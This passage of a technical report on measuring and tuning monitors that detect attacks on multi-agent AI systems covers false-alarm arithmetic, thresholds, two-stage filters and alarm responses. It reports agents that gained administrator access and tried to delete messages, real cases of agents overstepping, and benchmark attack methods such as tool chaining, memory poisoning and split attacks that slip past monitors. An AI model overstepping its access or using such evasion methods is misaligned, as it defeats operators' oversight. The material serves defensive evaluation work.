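It was also unclear why many agents, including all 11 organisers of the attack, had stopped by early on 12 July. An outside process probably ended many of the runs at once, but the transcripts don't show what it was.

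The message board may not be intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but found no attempt that succeeded. They think major changes are unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

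## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI investigating one incident. An operator can't do that for every alarm, so a detector is usable only if people can keep up with the alarms it raises. A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee this, because attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in test sets.

### A hundred attacks in a million chains

Suppose a company's agents complete a million chains of work, each running from a user's request to the last agent's final action, and 100 of the chains are attacks. (These numbers are invented.) In the Oxford benchmark, the action monitor flagged 94% of decomposition attacks with at most 10% false positives. At exactly those rates, it would raise 94 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Lower false-positive rates would give:

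| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 94 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 0.01% | 94 | 100 | 48% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would check about 11 false alarms for every real attack, compared with more than 1,000 at a rate of 10%. Eleven may be acceptable if each takes a few minutes to check. Perfect recall would add only six true alarms, so this company has far more to gain from reducing false alarms.

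Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says the field still has no clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate must be. An operator can work out the maximum rate from the number of alarms its staff can check.

### Twenty checks on one chain

False alarms also add up when several checks run on the same chain. If 20 independent checks each flag 1% of harmless work, they flag

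1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of harmless chains. To keep the rate for the whole chain at 0.1%, each check could flag only about 0.005%.

Checks that read the same brief probably make some of the same mistakes, so they aren't independent. If each of 20 checks errs 1% of the time, the share of chains with at least one error could be as low as 1%, if all the checks always err together, or as high as 20%, if no two ever do. The operator therefore has to measure this rate on whole chains.

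Counting alarms in live use isn't enough either, because the count doesn't separate correct alarms from mistaken ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one denial by auto mode's classifier, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure supports neither claim without a breakdown of how many denials were correct.

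### How many harmless traces to test

Showing that a detector has a very low false-positive rate takes a large test. According to *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a detector that raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless samples could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.038%, at 95% confidence. In the example above, that could mean 384 false alarms. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 38,400 harmless samples with no false alarms.

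The samples also have to be varied. The 10,000 here came from templates, and thousands of variations on a few templates contain less information than thousands of different jobs. The test harness also caused false alarms by sending about 250 samples a second, which a monitor for unusual request rates correctly treated as abnormal. Testers should replay traces at a realistic speed.

### Choosing the test data

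A sound test needs separate data for building the detector, choosing its threshold and measuring how well it works. Some types of attack should appear only in the final measurement, because future attackers won't limit themselves to the types used to build the detector.

Training a guard model on traces like those it will check can greatly increase its recall. In *BraveGuard* (2026), off-the-shelf guard models had an average recall of 20% to 29% on long traces of agents using computers, depending on the model that ran the agent. Guards trained on generated traces of this kind reached 82% to 92%. This supports training on agents' traces, but it doesn't show how the guards would handle an unfamiliar attack.

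Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a better test of that with Anthropic. Apollo shared attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The harmless data should include work that resembles an attack, as CSTM-Bench's difficult harmless scenarios do. For the staff mailing, this could be a newsletter that requires the same address lookup and bulk message. The harmless data should also include ordinary traffic, which is harder to obtain because it contains private data.

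*SWE-BENIGN* (2026) provides 4,000 real tool calls from Claude Code sessions in which the agent worked without asking permission. The paper warns against treating the share of these calls that a monitor blocks as its false-positive rate in deployment. One reason is that the ten most active of 69 users made 67% of the calls from which the sample was drawn. The calls also have no individual harm labels, so some alarms could be correct.

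A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on which calls are counted. In this dataset, 1,890 of the 4,000 calls go ahead without review under auto mode's rules. If a monitor wrongly blocked 21 of the other 2,110, its false-positive rate would be 0.5% of all calls but 1.0% of the calls it reviewed.

### Setting the threshold and scoring the result

Once the operator knows how many false alarms it can handle, it can choose a threshold using harmless traces set aside for this purpose. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it picks the score that one in 1,000 of those traces exceeds. With only 1,000 traces, the threshold would depend on a single unusual trace, so tens of thousands would be better.

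The false-positive rate on new data will differ somewhat from the rate on calibration data. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of web attacks, set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless calibration traffic, which then flagged 4.2% to 5.5% of harmless test traffic. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) made its final test harder by keeping random long-context traffic out of both training and validation.

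The main score should count each chain once, however many alarms it sets off. It should also record when the first alarm came, relative to the harm window and to the first irreversible action. Measuring this timing requires labels on individual steps. *ATBench* (2026) labels only complete traces as safe or unsafe, so its labels can't be used to distinguish a timely alarm from one that comes after the damage.

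Some traces will produce no verdict, perhaps because a log is missing or the monitor's request fails. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, discuss this problem in tests of whether an attack on a model succeeded. Many testing tools record an attempt they can't score as a failed attack, which hides the most serious cases if those are the hardest to score. In a detector test, counting every failed request as an alarm would inflate recall and the false-positive rate, while dropping failed requests would hide attacks that the detector never examined. Testers should report traces without a verdict as a separate outcome.

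The results should also report delay and cost. The delay should include the detector's running time, since an attack can finish before the detector does. *Escalate or Close* estimates that screening ten million short web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with a fast model called Jev and $614,000 with another called Clef. Jev read about 600 tokens per request. In SWE-BENIGN, the median transcript has about 15,600 tokens in a compact form and 82,400 in a fuller one. At Jev's price per token, ten million readings a day would cost about $2.4 million a year for the compact form and $12.6 million for the fuller one, although reusing text the model has already processed would reduce this.

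### AgentLAB

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested six agents on 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments. GPT-5.1 planned each attack and judged whether it was working. A Qwen model without safety training wrote the messages or planted content, revising them in response to what the agent did. The success rates for three of the agents were:

| Attack | Method | Maximum turns | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
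|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intent hijacking | Persuade the agent to do the harmful task | 7 | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | Request harmless calls that add up to harm | 20 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Gradually change the agent's goal through content it reads | 15 | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | Add a harmful task to the user's task through planted content | 5 | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0% |
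| Memory poisoning | Plant false preferences in the agent's memory | 12 | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

(The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but these five figures average 60.2%.)

Tool chaining, the closest of the five to a decomposition attack, worked best against all six agents. Spreading an injection over several turns, instead of planting a single message, also helped against some of them. It raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% against Gemini.

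Jiang and colleagues tested defences built for one-shot attacks against long ones, and the results were more mixed than their conclusion that such defences don't transfer reliably. With GPT-4o as the agent, a classifier that looks for instructions in tool results cut the success rate of task injection from 79.9% to 12.7% and of objective drifting from 79.2% to 13.3%. Llama Guard cut tool chaining only from 94.1% to 64.7%, probably because the individual requests look harmless. The comparison doesn't show how often either classifier would interrupt legitimate work, so we can't tell from it whether they are usable.

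AgentLAB measures whether an attack works, not whether a monitor detects it. To test a detector, researchers could record the attack traces and add harmless ones. For three of the five attack types, AgentLAB already pairs each harmful task with a harmless one.

### TraceSafe

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested guards rather than agents, giving 13 general language models and 7 specialised guardrails more than 1,000 traces of multi-step tool use. The traces cover 12 kinds of risk, from prompt injection and privacy leaks to ordinary errors such as hallucinations.

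The general models consistently did better than the specialised guardrails. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with scores on tests of turning structured data into text, but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. Operators therefore shouldn't choose a guard for agents by how well it resists jailbreaks in chat.

An automated summary of *TraceSafe* gives detection rates of 19% to 23% for Llama Guard 3 and about 83% for Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. Comparing the two fairly also requires their false-positive rates, because a model can detect more by flagging more of everything.

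Chen and colleagues also found that detection improved in longer traces, whereas some monitors in *The Oversight Gap* failed on long sessions. According to the summary, TraceSafe compares traces of about five steps with traces of 15 or more, while *The Oversight Gap* went up to 64 turns. Extra steps might improve detection at first and then make it worse, which would explain both results.

According to the summary, TraceSafe creates unsafe traces by inserting a risk at a chosen step of a normal trace. It therefore mainly tests whether a guard can find a bad step, but an attack split across several agents may have no step that is bad on its own.

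### Adding handoffs to the test

Neither benchmark tests handoffs between agents. AgentLAB uses cooperating models to carry out an attack, but each attack targets one agent. TraceSafe's traces are sequences of tool calls. So neither can show whether a detector would connect steps in different agents' logs or flag a brief that left out a restriction.

*UniGuard* (2026) lists about 2,000 labelled multi-agent traces, roughly half of them unsafe. It sorts them by type of failure, such as acting without approval or trusting a tool's result too much, so its categories don't isolate the effect of a handoff between agents.

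A more direct test would keep the attack the same and change only how the agents share the work. For the staff mailing, testers could have one agent make all the calls, then divide the same calls among two agents and then three. They could do the same with the honest newsletter. If recall fell as the number of agents rose, the handoffs would be the likely cause.

The testers could then change one other condition at a time. They could add 10, 100 or 1,000 harmless calls before the mailing, delete the data agent's log, or remove the trace identifiers. A detector that fails without the data agent's log might still be usable, but the operator would need an alert whenever that log stopped arriving.

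### Synthetic traces and attackers who don't adapt

Language models wrote many of the attacks in these tests, so the wording and tool results may differ from those in real attacks. Anthropic's 52 cases of agents overstepping are real, but they include only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later. The set leaves out actions that nobody noticed, so the classifier's 17% miss rate may understate how often it misses the subtlest cases. The small sample also makes that rate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

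A test with a fixed list of attacks also doesn't show what happens after an attacker learns how the detector behaves. Attackers can study a defence before choosing their attack, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences. AgentLAB's attacker adapts to the agent's responses, which is different from adapting to a separate monitor.

Testers can let attackers see whether each attempt raised an alarm and try again, as testers of the clustering monitor did. Recall after one, ten and 100 attempts would then be more useful than a single figure. Testers also need to check that the attack still works after each change, because the attacker may have evaded the detector only by giving up the harmful goal.

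### A cheap filter and a costly second reader

A single model with a very low false-positive rate may cost too much to run on every chain. A two-stage detector runs a cheap filter on every chain and sends only the flagged ones to a more expensive model.

In the million-chain example, suppose the filter has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and costs $0.001 per chain. The reader costs $0.05 per chain, and confirms 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless chains that it receives. The results would be:

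| | Attacks | Harmless chains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the filter | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the filter | 94 | 99,990 |
| Confirmed by the reader | 85 | 1,000 |

The two stages cost about $6,000, compared with $50,000 for sending everything to the reader. Precision rises from 0.09% to 8%, but the detector misses nine more attacks.

Noumi and colleagues express this gain through the *likelihood ratio*, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds that the alarm is real. If the two stages err independently, their ratios multiply. Here the filter's ratio is 9.4 and the reader's is 90, so the combined ratio is 846, which raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 12.

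The gain shrinks if the filter and the reader make some of the same mistakes, and vanishes if the reader repeats all of the filter's errors. But a second prompt to the same model can still help. Anthropic's auto mode uses one model for both stages and changes only the final instruction, yet the second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also raised the miss rate on real oversteps from 6.6% to 17%. This result contradicts Noumi and colleagues' claim that two prompts to the same model are just "one detector with extra latency", though a different model might work better still.

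A detector can't catch an attack that the filter in front of it never forwards. In *Escalate or Close*, Jev alone flagged 99% of one type of web attack that was absent from the training data. When a simple text model forwarded only the top 20% of traffic to Jev, that share fell to 19%. With a stronger language model as the filter, it was 79%. With a rule-based filter that had never trained on attacks, it was 97%, but that filter missed most authentication bypasses. Each step of a split attack may look ordinary, so a filter for these attacks also needs at least a short summary of the whole chain.

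Operators can estimate the filter's recall much better by adding known test attacks to the traffic than by sending the reader a random sample of unflagged chains. In the example, the filter misses six attacks among roughly 900,000 unflagged chains, so a 1% sample has only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

### What to do with an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the operator can log it, ask someone, hold the next irreversible call, or stop all the agents in the chain. How certain the operator should be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

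Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of responding to a false alarm and D the damage that a response prevents when the alarm is real. Responding is worthwhile if pD > (1 − p)C, which gives

p > C / (C + D).

Suppose a response would prevent $10,000 of damage. Holding a message for a quick check is worthwhile when p is above 0.02% if the check costs $2. If stopping the chain costs $500, p has to be above 4.8%. At a false-positive rate of 10% in the first table, holding the message would be worthwhile but stopping the chain would not. At 0.1%, either would be worthwhile. An operator can therefore set several thresholds, with a low one for logging and higher ones for more disruptive responses.

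Asking the user for approval is not very reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, a vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that frequent requests tire people.

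Users look more closely at some questions than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. For the staff mailing, it would be useful to tell the user that an outside email had led to a message to every employee, and ask whether to send it. If the user may be the attacker, the question has to go to the operator instead.

Holding the irreversible call is often a good compromise. The agents could finish drafting the staff mailing while someone checks where the request came from, because the harm begins only when the messages go out. Holding works less well against an attacker who only collects information, since each answer may reveal too much. It also requires someone to be available to decide. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches its limit on blocked actions, it ends the process.

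Once the operator has good evidence of an attack, stopping one agent may not be enough. If the operator stopped only the third agent in the staff mailing, the planning agent could look for another way to send the messages. The operator should use the trace identifier to find every agent working on the job, stop them together, withdraw the permissions they received for it and cancel any later jobs they scheduled. Before clearing the agents' memory or deleting files, it should save copies for the investigators.
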